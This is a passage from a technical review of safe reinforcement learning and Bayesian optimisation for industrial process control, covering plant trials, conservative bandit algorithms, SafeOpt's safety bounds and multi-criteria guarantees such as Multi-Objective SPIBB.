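Each plant test lasted 1 to 1.5 hours and compared conditions before and after the operators began following the recommendations. At the Nanning power station, efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% over the starting value at loads of 270, 290 and 310 megawatts. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% improvement at a 600-megawatt unit, if it lasted, would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

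But the largest increase is a poor measure of the average gain, because it reflects only the best moment of the test. Suppose efficiency varies randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The highest of 60 independent readings would then be, on average, about 0.46 points above the starting value, even with no improvement. Readings taken a minute apart are probably not independent, which would make this effect smaller.

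Other measurements support a real improvement. The carbon left in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the exhaust temperature all fell, and nitrogen oxides stayed fairly stable. But operators may have paid closer attention during a test, and an hour is too short to reveal problems such as deposits building up in the boiler. Comparing the results with hours when the same operators tried to raise efficiency without the recommendations would have isolated the policy's contribution.

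### Water and wastewater

A trial at a wastewater plant in Lleida, Spain, lasted much longer. The plant handles 96,000 cubic metres a day, according to WaterWorld's *Spanish wastewater “smart plant” cuts energy, sludge and chemical use* (2016). IBM researchers and Aqualia, the water company that runs the plant, tested a system based on a constrained Markov decision process, which optimises an objective while keeping other quantities within limits.

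In *Unleashing Analytics to Reduce Costs and Improve Quality in Wastewater Treatment* (2019), Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and colleagues built a simulator from historical sensor data and estimated the probability of the plant moving from each state to another. The system used these probabilities to recommend how to run the plant.

*IBM Cognitive Technology Helps Aqualia to Reduce Costs and Save Resources* reports that, in a one-year pilot, electricity use fell by 13.5%, the chemicals needed to remove phosphorus by 14% and sludge production by 17%. The pilot covered every season, unlike the 35-day Yokkaichi test and the cooling trial with alternating days. But rain and industrial discharges change the amount and strength of the wastewater from year to year, so a comparison with an earlier year has to adjust for these changes. Wastewater plants also tend to run conservatively, as Zadorojniy and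 colleagues point out, so part of the saving could have come from giving up an unnecessary safety margin.

Operators at the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, used to adjust by hand the dose of coagulant, which makes fine particles clump so that filters can remove them. An agent from the company RL Core now chooses the dose within limits that the operators manage. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports a 13% reduction in chemical use. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* gives the same figure and adds a 15% reduction in the water used to clean the filters, but describes both as possible gains. The local news outlet Big West Country cites a toolkit that credits the town's system with a 75% reduction in chemicals.

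The 13% and 75% figures are far apart, though they might refer to different chemicals or periods. Without the underlying amounts, neither is reliable enough for another plant to use in a forecast.

According to the toolkit, the town also began checking water quality every five minutes instead of once a day. As in the cooling plants, a fixed rule using the same measurements might have achieved part of the saving.

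The table summarises the live cases above.

| Plant | Incumbent | Design and length | Measure and result | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, butadiene column | Operators adjusting two valves | Before and after; 35 days, then about a year | Steam for holding the level, and related CO2: down 40% | Simulator, six months of advice, rule-based limits, interlocks, return to conventional operation |
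| Fadhili, gas treatment | Not named; needed more manual intervention | Introduction in three phases; length not given | Amine and steam: down 10–15%; power: down about 5% | Simulator, existing safety functions |
| Nanning, coal-fired power | Operators with semi-automatic controls | Before and after at three loads; 1–1.5 hours each | Largest rise in combustion efficiency: 0.31–0.52% | Operators applied the recommendations; constraints in training |
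| Lleida, wastewater | The plant's usual operation | One-year pilot | Electricity: down 13.5%; phosphorus chemicals: down 14%; sludge: down 17% | Constraints in the optimisation |
| Drayton Valley, drinking water | Operators adjusting the dose | In use since 2024 | Chemicals: down 13%, or 75% in another account | Limits managed by operators |

### Comparisons with automatic controllers

Some studies do involve a PID loop or another automatic controller. In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the acidity of an open photobioreactor, a pond or channel in which algae grow, and deployed it at an industrial site. The controller first learned to imitate the recorded behaviour of a PID controller. Imitation gives it a reasonable starting point, but does not alone prevent it from getting worse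 once it starts to change its behaviour.

A PID loop can also be a weak baseline if nobody has maintained it. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of predictions at a water-treatment plant, notes that engineers tune PID controllers when they commission a plant and that the tuning can become unsuitable over time.

*Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System* (2025) tested an offline learner on a working thickener at a copper mine. A thickener lets solids settle out of a slurry, and operators want the paste leaving the bottom to have a steady concentration. The learner followed the target concentration with an error more than 12% lower than that of other controllers. If the error's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.88 percentage points, the 1.65 rule would let the average move only 0.2 points closer to a limit, and the mine would have to work out what that is worth.

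*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* (Park, Shim and Lee) compares offline learning with model predictive control built from the same operating data. Neither method is built from better information, so the comparison is useful for a plant that has to choose between them.

*HOFLON* (2025) addresses the start-up of a polymerisation reactor and changes of grade on a paper machine, which a few expert operators usually handle. The method learns from records of past transitions which conditions the plant can reach and how much long-run reward each action is likely to bring. The paper compares it with Implicit Q-Learning, another offline learning algorithm. HOFLON does better, which shows that it makes better use of the records, but plant managers still need to know how it compares with their own operators.

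### Simulated gains on a steel line

A project at the steel company Severstal comes closest to a baseline-relative design. *The reinforcement learning-based approach for the adaptive speed regulation* (Bogomolova, Kingsep and Voskresenskii, 2020) describes work on a pickling line, where steel strip passes through acid baths that remove oxide. Workers weld the strips end to end before the baths and cut them apart afterwards. The strip in the baths has to keep moving during both operations, so the line stores spare strip in two buffers called loopers.

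An ordinary controller calculates a safe speed every second, and the learned agent adds to it. The agent's reward is the speed it adds, minus a penalty if a looper becomes too full or too empty. If the agent adds nothing, the line runs exactly as it would under the ordinary controller. That guarantee doesn't hold when the agent adds speed, because the extra speed can use up the strip stored in the loopers and stop the line later.

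Bogomolova and colleagues calculated almost all their estimates on a simulated line, using artificial strip data because they had too few real records. Such results can justify a plant trial, but they don't measure the benefit at the plant. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RL Core's Rao uses a simulation to forecast savings of 15–20% for a new customer whose power bill is about a quarter of a million a month, but says the company would be happy with 5%. On that bill, the difference between 5% and 20% is about 37,500 a month.

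## Does a cumulative loss budget protect the worst shift?

A cumulative loss budget limits a plant's total loss but not its loss in any single shift. In the running example, with alpha at 0.05, a month of operation under the incumbent (90 shifts) builds up a budget of 450 units. The learning controller could then earn nothing for four shifts in a row, or 70 units per shift for 18 in a row, without violating the guarantee.

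The permitted loss grows as long as the plant runs well. After a year on the incumbent controller, the budget is 5,475 units, enough to cover 57 shifts (19 days) with no margin.

Conservative UCB would not normally use the budget this way, because it needs only one shift to drop an alternative that earns 70. It reacts much more slowly to a controller that has already done well. Suppose the alternative averages 104 over its first 200 shifts, then develops a fault and earns nothing. The earlier good results outweigh the first bad ones, so the algorithm runs the faulty controller for 13 consecutive shifts before the budget check returns the plant to the incumbent. An operator would step in long before that, even though the total never drops below the floor.

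A rule that acts within the shift protects the worst shift much better. If the alternative earns nothing for the first hour of an eight-hour shift and the incumbent then takes over and earns at its usual rate, the shift still earns 87.5 instead of the usual 100.

### When the worst shift is bad luck

Judging a trial by its worst shift has a different weakness, which is that even the incumbent could fail. Suppose management rejects any controller that has a shift below 80. The incumbent falls below 80 in about one shift in 160, so over 270 shifts, or 90 days, it has about an 81% chance of being rejected, if margins are normally distributed and independent.

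The longer a controller runs, the worse its worst shift is likely to be. The median for the incumbent's worst shift is 80.6 over 90 shifts, 77.6 over 270 and 74.2 over a year. If two equally good controllers share 270 shifts, and one runs for 180 of them, it has a two-in-three chance of having the worst shift. Giving both controllers equal time removes this bias, but the comparison still depends on one shift.

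### Four ways to score the same 270 shifts

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst 5% of shifts, uses more of the data. The table compares it with three other criteria for the incumbent and two imaginary replacements. The first replacement averages 104.4 in normal operation but trips in one of every 250 shifts and earns nothing for that shift, so its overall average is 104. The second averages only 98, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 8.

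| Controller | Expected total | Median worst shift | CVaR, worst 5% | Expected shifts below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 27,000 | 77.6 | 83.5 | 1.7 |
| Replacement that trips | 28,075 | 0 | 80.6 | 1.4 |
| Steadier replacement | 26,460 | 86.8 | 89.7 | Almost none |

The replacement that trips beats the incumbent on the total and the number of bad shifts, but loses to it on the worst shift and CVaR. Counting bad shifts makes it look good because a shift at 79 and a shift at zero count the same. The steadier replacement is the best of the three on every criterion except the total, and its average of 98 meets a floor of 95.

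If the reward includes the full cost of a trip, the plant earns more with the replacement that has trips, because the total already accounts for them. The other criteria matter when the reward leaves something out, such as a missed delivery or compressor wear, or when the plant could not survive a very bad week.

CVaR is also hard to measure. The worst 5% of 270 shifts is 13 or 14 shifts, so a single trip lowers the measured CVaR by about 6 units. About a third of 270-shift trials of this replacement would contain no trip, and in those trials none of the four criteria would reveal the problem. The plant would have to run the replacement for 748 shifts, or about eight months, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trip.

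Laroche and colleagues calculated the CVaR they reported for SPIBB over trained policies, not over shifts. A good score means that an unlucky log seldom produces a poor policy, but the policy could still often have a terrible shift.

### What managers accept during a trial

The evidence on how managers weigh rare bad outcomes is thin. *VABO* (2021) assumes that many industrial systems can accept small, brief violations of a limit to speed up the search for better settings, but cannot accept large ones. Its method therefore sets a budget for violation penalties, which can rise with the size of the violation. For example, if a plant penalized the square of the shortfall below 80, one shift at zero would use as much of the budget as 64 shifts at 70.

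The facility managers in the BCOOLER cooling trials accepted a small number of violations, but violations are harder to accept on some equipment. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes a proton accelerator whose safety system stops the beam if one monitor exceeds its limit. Restarting takes time, and staff often consider exceeding the limit unacceptable.

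None of these sources measures how much average margin a manager would give up to avoid one very bad shift. Before the trial, a plant could show its own managers figures like those in the table and record which controller they would choose.

### A floor in every round

A stage-wise guarantee applies the floor to each round separately, so the learner cannot build up a budget for trials and needs another way to collect its first information.

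*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) proposed varying the baseline's action slightly. This works only if the reward floor is below the baseline's expected reward, since otherwise even a small variation could violate the guarantee.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, develop the idea further. Like Kazerouni and colleagues, they assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features. On a plant, the features could be changes to several setpoints. In each round their main algorithm, SCLTS, does the following:

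1. It estimates the weights from past results and works out which other weights are also plausible.
2. It lists the actions that would meet the floor under every plausible set of weights.
3. It adds some random variation to the estimated weights and finds the listed action that looks best under them.
4. It plays that action if the past actions have varied enough in every direction to make the estimates reliable.
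5. If they have not, or if the list is empty, it plays a blend of the baseline action and a small random one.

The largest safe share for the random part of the blend is

alpha × (lowest baseline reward) / (highest baseline reward + S)

where S is the largest possible length of the vector of weights. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible is 1, the baseline always earns 0.8, and S is 1. With alpha at 0.05 the share is 0.04 / 1.8, or 2.2%. The learner moves the settings 2.2% of the way from the baseline towards a random point, which cannot lower the expected reward by more than 5%.

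The set of actions must be convex, so any blend of two permitted actions must also be permitted. That suits a temperature setpoint, but not a pump that is either on or off. It also rules out the choice in the running example, where each shift is assigned to one controller or the other. The weighted sum is also restrictive, because margin may drop suddenly near a limit, where a small move can cause a far larger loss than the formula allows.

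Moradipari and colleagues prove that regret grows with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does without the floor. Their bound on the number of rounds spent on the cautious blend grows only logarithmically with time, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's grows with the square root. However, the new bound grows with 1 / alpha⁴, so halving the permitted loss can multiply it by 16. With two adjustable settings, the scaling above and the running example's noise, the bound is more than 20 million cautious shifts, while a year has only 1,095 shifts. It therefore does not guarantee that the plant would move beyond the blend in its first year.

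The paper also covers a baseline whose expected reward is unknown, as long as the learner knows a minimum for it. Not knowing the exact reward multiplies the order of the bound on cautious rounds by (2 − alpha)², or about 3.8 at an alpha of 0.05.

In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline earned 0.5 and the floor was 0.4. The algorithm's expected reward started close to 0.475 and stayed above the floor for all 3,000 rounds shown. Smaller values of alpha led to higher regret because the algorithm relied on the baseline for longer.

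### Sharing information between similar units

A company with many similar units could learn faster by pooling their data. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, published in May 2026, assumes the reward weights of all the units depend on a few shared factors. Each unit first runs a blend of its baseline and a random action. The algorithm then estimates the shared factors from all the units' data, and each unit takes the action that looks best.

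If T units with d features share r factors, the paper's regret bound after N rounds is of order √(rNT), compared with Td√N for solving each problem separately. In the paper's default simulation, with 100 units, 100 features and two factors, the bound for separate learning is about 700 times as large. This ratio leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and few companies have 100 similar reactors.

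The floor is also less secure than in SCLTS. After the first stage, the algorithm does not check individual actions against the floor. The proof requires enough data for accurate estimates and assumes that the features of the chosen actions are independent draws from a normal distribution. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is restrictive once the algorithm starts choosing actions itself. In tests on synthetic data and film ratings from the MovieLens database, the algorithm met the constraints throughout.

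### A floor in every episode

StepMix, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, keeps to the floor in every episode, such as one batch or one day. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and finds an optimistic policy, the one that could plausibly earn the most.
2. It builds a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. The most cautious candidate uses the baseline throughout.
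3. It calculates a pessimistic value for each candidate's expected reward.
4. It picks the candidate with the fewest baseline steps that still meets the floor.
5. It blends this candidate with the next bolder one, so that the pessimistic value of the blend exactly equals the floor.

Suppose an episode is a day of three shifts and the floor is 285. Using the optimistic policy only in the last shift gives a pessimistic value of 288, and using it in the last two shifts gives 270. StepMix always uses the optimistic policy in the last shift and uses it in the second with probability 1/6. The pessimistic value of the day is then 5/6 × 288 + 1/6 × 270 = 285.

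This average includes the random draw. On a day when the draw selects the optimistic policy for the second shift, the pessimistic value is 270, which is below the floor. The paper also presents EpsMix, which draws once per episode and runs either the baseline or the optimistic policy throughout. The paper describes it as less conservative because the selected policy may be below the floor in that episode even though the average over the draw is not.

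With high probability, the regret of StepMix after K episodes is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA × gap × (1/allowance² + S/allowance)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The gap is the difference between the best policy's expected reward and the baseline's, and the allowance is the difference between the baseline's and the floor. Only the first term grows with K, and it matches the best possible rate without a floor. Halving the allowance can quadruple the last term, but that term disappears if the baseline is already optimal.

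Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on random problems with five states, five actions and three steps. Neither algorithm broke the constraint in any setting, while a standard algorithm without a floor broke it in the early episodes. Tighter floors delayed learning.

The researchers also replaced the known baseline with one learned from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes, and the results changed little. If an episode is a day, 5,000 episodes is almost 14 years of records, for a problem with only five states. The method also assumes that every episode starts from the same state, so the guarantee would not hold for a heat exchanger that stays fouled overnight.

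### Tuning a controller inside a safe set

Many plant operators would prefer to keep the incumbent controller and adjust only its settings, such as the gains of a PID loop. Bayesian optimisation does this in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next setting. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only settings that the model predicts will stay above a performance floor.

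The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives every setting a predicted performance and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near settings the plant has already tried and grows with distance from them. A function called the kernel determines how quickly it grows, and the kernel's length scale is roughly the distance over which performance can change substantially.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, use a version with these steps:

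1. For every setting, calculate a lower and an upper bound by subtracting and adding beta standard deviations to the prediction. They set beta to 2.
2. Put a setting in the safe set if its lower bound is at or above the floor.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could be the best, and those where a good result would bring new settings into the safe set.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest bounds.
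5. Update the model with the result and repeat.

The floor must be below the incumbent's own performance, or the search cannot start. Suppose engineers want to adjust a temperature setpoint in the running example. They know the incumbent's setpoint earns 100, expect the performance of other setpoints to differ from that with a standard deviation of 10, and choose a length scale of 5 degrees. With the kernel from the quadrotor paper, the safe set initially extends 0.8 degrees on either side of the incumbent's setpoint if the floor is 95, and 0.15 degrees if it is 99. With a floor of 100, the safe set contains only the incumbent's setpoint, because any change carries some uncertainty.

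Noise then determines how fast the safe set grows. The setpoint at the edge of the initial set has a lower bound of 95. If the plant tries that setpoint for one shift and earns 103, the bound rises only to 95.5, because margins vary so much from shift to shift. If a week of 21 shifts averages 103, the bound rises to 99.2, and the method can consider setpoints further out.

### Thirty flights, a heated room and two accelerators

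Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version on a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm adjusted two gains of the controller that moved the drone forwards and backwards, starting from gains that were stable but performed poorly. Each experiment was a one-metre move, measured over five seconds. They set the performance floor slightly below what the initial controller achieved.

In 30 experiments the algorithm found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and it never tried a setting that performed below the floor. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with gains that made the drone unstable. The drone needed two and a half minutes of measured flight, but a plant running 30 week-long trials would need seven months.

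*Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a slower process. The researchers tuned a room's heating controller on a simulator from Siemens, using weather measurements from one Swiss winter. Each trial took a day, and SafeOpt explored so slowly that performance was still poor when the heating season ended. They replaced it with a rule that tries the safe setting with the lowest plausible cost. This rule doesn't try settings just to expand the safe set, so it could miss much better ones, but in the simulation it cut costs by 32% compared with the existing settings.

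The cost gave equal weight to the room's warm-up time, the temperature overshoot, the valve's movement and the controller's output. Only the controller's output represented energy use, so the 32% is not an energy saving.

The largest installations in these tests were two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, where Kirschner and colleagues tuned up to 16 settings under as many as 224 constraints. They limited the size of each change because the machines' other feedback systems could not follow abrupt ones. Their software also displayed the predicted safe region during tuning, so operators could correct the model if its uncertainty estimates looked too small. They report promising results on both machines.

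### How wide should the bounds be?

SafeOpt's safety depends on the true performance lying within the bounds. Theory gives a value of beta for which this holds with a chosen probability, but that value is often so large that the algorithm can hardly explore. Researchers therefore usually set beta to a constant such as 2 or 3, which invalidates the guarantee.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the effect on 100 randomly generated functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. With beta at 2, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, though the share varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. A user who interpreted two standard deviations as 95% confidence would have expected far fewer. These results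 come from artificial functions, so they do not give the failure rate at a plant.

Using the theoretical beta solves only part of the problem, because its formula needs an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a plant. In their experiments, setting the limit too low led to significant safety violations.

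Their alternative, LoSBO, requires two numbers that engineers can interpret: the fastest rate at which performance can change with the setting, and the largest possible measurement error. Suppose margin changes by at most 2 units per degree, and a week's average of 103 is wrong by at most 4. Setpoints within (103 − 4 − 95) / 2 = 2 degrees of the measured one are then safe. For a single shift, the error could easily be 24, and no setpoint would qualify. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so the guarantee would hold only while errors stayed within the bound the engineers chose.

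The maximum rate of change is also hard to know on a plant where margin falls sharply near a limit. Engineers could estimate it from trials, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues point out that those trials would already have to be safe. Simulations or knowledge of the physics may give a usable figure instead.

Other researchers are trying to relax the assumptions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data with a statistical guarantee and tests the method on a real inverted pendulum. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) allows noise whose spread varies or that sometimes takes extreme values, as often happens in plant data, and tests the method on synthetic problems and a simulated robot arm.

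Practice had changed little by September 2026, when *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reported that most applications still used a constant beta. The review describes this as a potentially useful form of caution, even though the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

### The margin of a single shift

Even with correct bounds, all these methods protect an average. Stage-wise bandits and StepMix keep expected reward above a minimum. SafeOpt does the same for a setting's underlying performance, but individual measurements vary around that value because of noise. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to separate limits, such as a maximum overshoot, but these also apply to underlying values rather than individual measurements. Kirschner and colleagues therefore recommend an extra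 margin when measurements are noisy and the aim is to avoid individual violations.

In the running example, the extra margin would have to be large. A controller with an expected margin of exactly 95 in every shift meets a stage-wise guarantee at an alpha of 0.05. If its standard deviation is 8, like the incumbent's, about eight of its 270 shifts fall below 80, compared with fewer than two for the incumbent.

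A controller with a standard deviation of 8 would need an average margin of at least 108 to have a 95% chance of getting through 270 shifts without one below 80. Neither controller in the example averages that much. A controller that averages 100 could have the same chance if it reduced its standard deviation to 5.6, but a lower bound on expected reward gives a learner no incentive to make that reduction.

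## What if the incumbent is judged on several criteria at once?

Most guarantees, such as Garcelon and colleagues' lower bound on cumulative performance, apply to a single number. Plant operators usually judge a controller on several criteria, and a combined score can rise while one of those criteria gets much worse.

### A gain of 4 with twice the off-spec product

Suppose the margin per shift in the running example comes from this formula:

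reward = tonnes produced − 0.5 × MWh of energy − 2 × tonnes of off-spec product

| Criterion | Incumbent | New controller | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, tonnes | 150 | 162 | +12 |
| Energy, MWh | 80 | 76 | +2 |
| Off-spec product, tonnes | 5 | 10 | −10 |
| Reward | 100 | 104 | +4 |

The new controller's total is well above a floor of 95. Off-spec product could rise to 14.5 tonnes before the total fell to 95. But the plant rejects the controller because its main customer will cancel the contract if off-spec product exceeds 7 tonnes a shift.

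Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that under any guarantee on a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. Drug trials have the same problem when they combine outcomes such as heart attack, stroke and death into one measure. The US drug regulator, the FDA, says in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that the combined result can look favourable while a more important component gets worse.

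### Better weights

The plant could raise the penalty for off-spec product from 2 units a tonne to 3. The incumbent would then earn 95 and the new controller 94, so the new controller would fail. But a controller that produced 165 tonnes with the same energy use and 10 tonnes of off-spec product would earn 97 and pass. Whatever the penalty per tonne, a controller can make more off-spec product than the incumbent and still pass if it gains enough on the other criteria.

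If 2 units a tonne is the full cost of off-spec product, the plant should accept the new controller. But here the cost jumps at 7 tonnes, which no fixed price per tonne can represent.

Weights are also hard to choose. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process in which a controller must move an output from 50 to 70 while limiting energy consumption and mechanical wear. The benchmark's standard reward counts only consumption and wear, so it encourages a learner to do nothing. A reward that counts only the distance from the target encourages violent swings. The researchers settled on

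reward = −[ (error / 10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × wear ]

With these weights, saving 100 units of consumption offsets an error of about 7. Consumption is typically around 400, so a controller that cut it by a quarter could hold the output at 63 instead of 70 without lowering its score.

The study judges controllers on performance, efficiency and reliability. The reward includes performance, which means reaching the target and staying there, and efficiency, which means low consumption and wear. Reliability is whether training produces a good controller every time, so it is not part of the reward. The researchers trained 50 agents with each of three learning algorithms and tested every agent for 200 steps. TD3 produced the best agent, but its training runs either succeeded or failed badly, and one failed agent drove the output to 100.

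| Controller | Total reward |
|---|---|
| PID, with the two other settings at neutral | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 agent | −204.92 |
| PID, with the two other settings at the values TD3 found | −203.46 |

The last controller, which the researchers call a hybrid, matched the best agent without the risk of a failed training run. However, the comparison shows little about the value of learning, because the settings TD3 found were at the ends of their ranges, −1 and +1. An engineer who tried the lowest, middle and highest value of each setting would have found them within nine combinations. The researchers work for Liveline Technologies, an industrial AI company that also funded the study.

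### Limits on some criteria

A limit of 7 tonnes on off-spec product rules out the new controller however much it gains on other criteria. Fixed limits work well when a contract or an emissions permit already sets them. For other criteria somebody has to invent a number, which Satija and colleagues consider the major limitation of learning under fixed constraints. A limit of 7 still allows 40% more off-spec product than the incumbent makes, but the incumbent would break a limit of 4. In the BCOOLER trial, the existing controls did break some of the limits.

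A limit can instead be relative to the incumbent. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, maximise one goal while keeping every "guardrail" outcome within a chosen percentage of its baseline value. The plant could, for example, let off-spec product rise by up to 20%, to 6 tonnes. The method works as follows:

1. It draws up a shortlist of policies that seem to meet all the guardrails, adding random noise so that no single record has much influence on the choice.
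2. It calculates joint confidence bounds for the shortlisted policies from the same data, with a correction for having used the data twice.
3. It returns the policy with the best estimated goal among those whose bounds satisfy every guardrail, or the baseline if there are none.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment in which a technology company texted some of its users. The goal was to retain more users without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. The test used 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records. The method found an acceptable new policy up to 300% more often than the alternatives, with no false approvals in the tests. But like other bandit methods, it ignores later effects, and it needs data in which every action had a known chance of occurring in every condition.

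### A separate promise for every criterion

Multi-Objective SPIBB, the method of Satija and colleagues, covers actions with later effects. It treats each criterion as a separate reward, and requires that

P[ for every criterion, value of new policy − value of baseline > −zeta ] > 1 − delta

Among the policies that meet this condition, the method looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of the criteria, using weights set by the user. The weights affect which of these policies is chosen, but they can't justify doing worse than the incumbent on any criterion. If an engineer mistakenly gives off-spec product a weight of zero, the condition still rules out policies that produce more of it than the incumbent does.

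The method extends Soft-SPIBB, which limits how far it can change the probabilities of actions that the log covers poorly. In each state, the new method chooses the action probabilities with the highest weighted value, subject to two conditions. The changes must fit within Soft-SPIBB's error budget, and the estimated result must be no worse than the baseline's on any criterion. With a single reward, the second condition is unnecessary because the baseline's own probabilities are always allowed, so the best choice cannot have a lower estimated value than the baseline.

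Suppose the log has plenty of data on three actions in one state. Compared with holding the feed rate, raising it gains 6 units from throughput and loses 4 through off-spec product. Lowering it loses 2 from throughput and saves 3 on off-spec product. With equal weights, the choices are:

| Policy in this state | Throughput | Off-spec product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: hold 80%, raise 10%, lower 10% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
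| Highest total: always raise | 6.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB: raise 44%, lower 56% | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

The third policy improves throughput and leaves off-spec product unchanged, although neither of its actions would be acceptable alone. The condition applies to each state separately, so the policy can't accept more off-spec product on one grade in return for a larger reduction on another, even if the plant would be better off on both criteria overall.

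The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − delta, no criterion falls below the baseline by more than

error budget × Vmax / (1 − gamma)

where Vmax is the largest possible value and gamma the discount factor. In the experiments gamma was 0.99 and the researchers often used an error budget of 0.1. At those settings, the permitted loss per step is ten times the largest possible reward, but two policies can never differ by more than twice that reward. The low failure rates in the experiments are therefore not a consequence of the theorem.

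### A grid with pits and a hospital's records

Satija and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random ten-by-ten grids. The two criteria were reaching the opposite corner quickly and avoiding pits. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal, and the logs held 10 to 2,000 runs. A failure meant doing worse than the baseline on either criterion, and delta was 0.1.

Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, whatever the size of the log. Adding the no-worse condition without the error budget helped, but still failed often on small logs. Multi-Objective SPIBB and the paper's other method, which tests candidate policies by importance sampling, both stayed below the 10% limit on average. Loosening Multi-Objective SPIBB's error budget led to more failures. With tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB gained more than the importance-sampling method from the same data.

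The second test used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of two treatments into 25 actions. One reward was for survival, and the other was a penalty for any treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for the patient's state. The table gives estimates from held-out patient records.

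| Policy | Weights | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum only | Survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | Survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum only | Equal | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | Equal | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Weighted sum only | Rarity only | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | Rarity only | 76.1 | 0.07 |

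When survival was the only goal, the weighted-sum policy doubled the penalty for rare treatments. Its survival score is hard to believe, since the maximum is 100 and about 14% of the patients died. It also recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 states where doctors usually gave none. Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93 of those states.

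The results still depended heavily on the choice of weights. With equal weights, both methods beat the doctors on both criteria, which Satija and colleagues describe as a rare case. With survival as the only goal, Multi-Objective SPIBB barely improved on the doctors, even though the equal-weights policy had a much higher survival score and also met the no-worse condition. The method can therefore miss large improvements that the condition allows.

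The researchers also tried deleting uncommon treatments from the records, this time defining them as those with fewer than 100 examples. This removed actions that a good policy needed, and an ordinary learner's survival score fell to 11.3. Keeping those treatments and penalising them separately gave a score of 86.8.

### The price of each extra criterion

In Multi-Objective SPIBB, adding criteria barely widens the error bounds, because most of the uncertainty is about how the plant moves between states, which is the same for every criterion. With ten states, three actions and delta at 0.05, going from one criterion to ten widens the bound by about 0.03%.

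The importance-sampling method needs more data as criteria are added because it divides delta among them. If delta is 0.05 and the estimates are normally distributed, three criteria make each bound 29% wider than it would be with one, so the method needs 67% more data to restore the original width. Ten criteria make each bound 57% wider and require about two and a half times as much data.

A plant trial of one finished controller doesn't need to divide delta among the criteria if the plant installs the controller only when it passes a non-inferiority test on every criterion. If each test is run at the 5% level, a controller that uses too much energy has at most a 5% chance of passing the energy test by luck, however many other tests there are. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves this for product tests at Spotify.

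A good controller can be rejected for failing any one test. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a controller that deserves to pass all ten will do so less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of a false rejection among the tests. The table applies this division to the running example. It assumes that the controller is exactly as good as the incumbent and that every criterion has the same ratio of tolerance to noise as the margin did.

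| Criteria | Power needed per test | Days of trial | Days if the plant also divides delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 132 | 132 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 211 | 281 |
| 10 | 98% | 292 | 457 |

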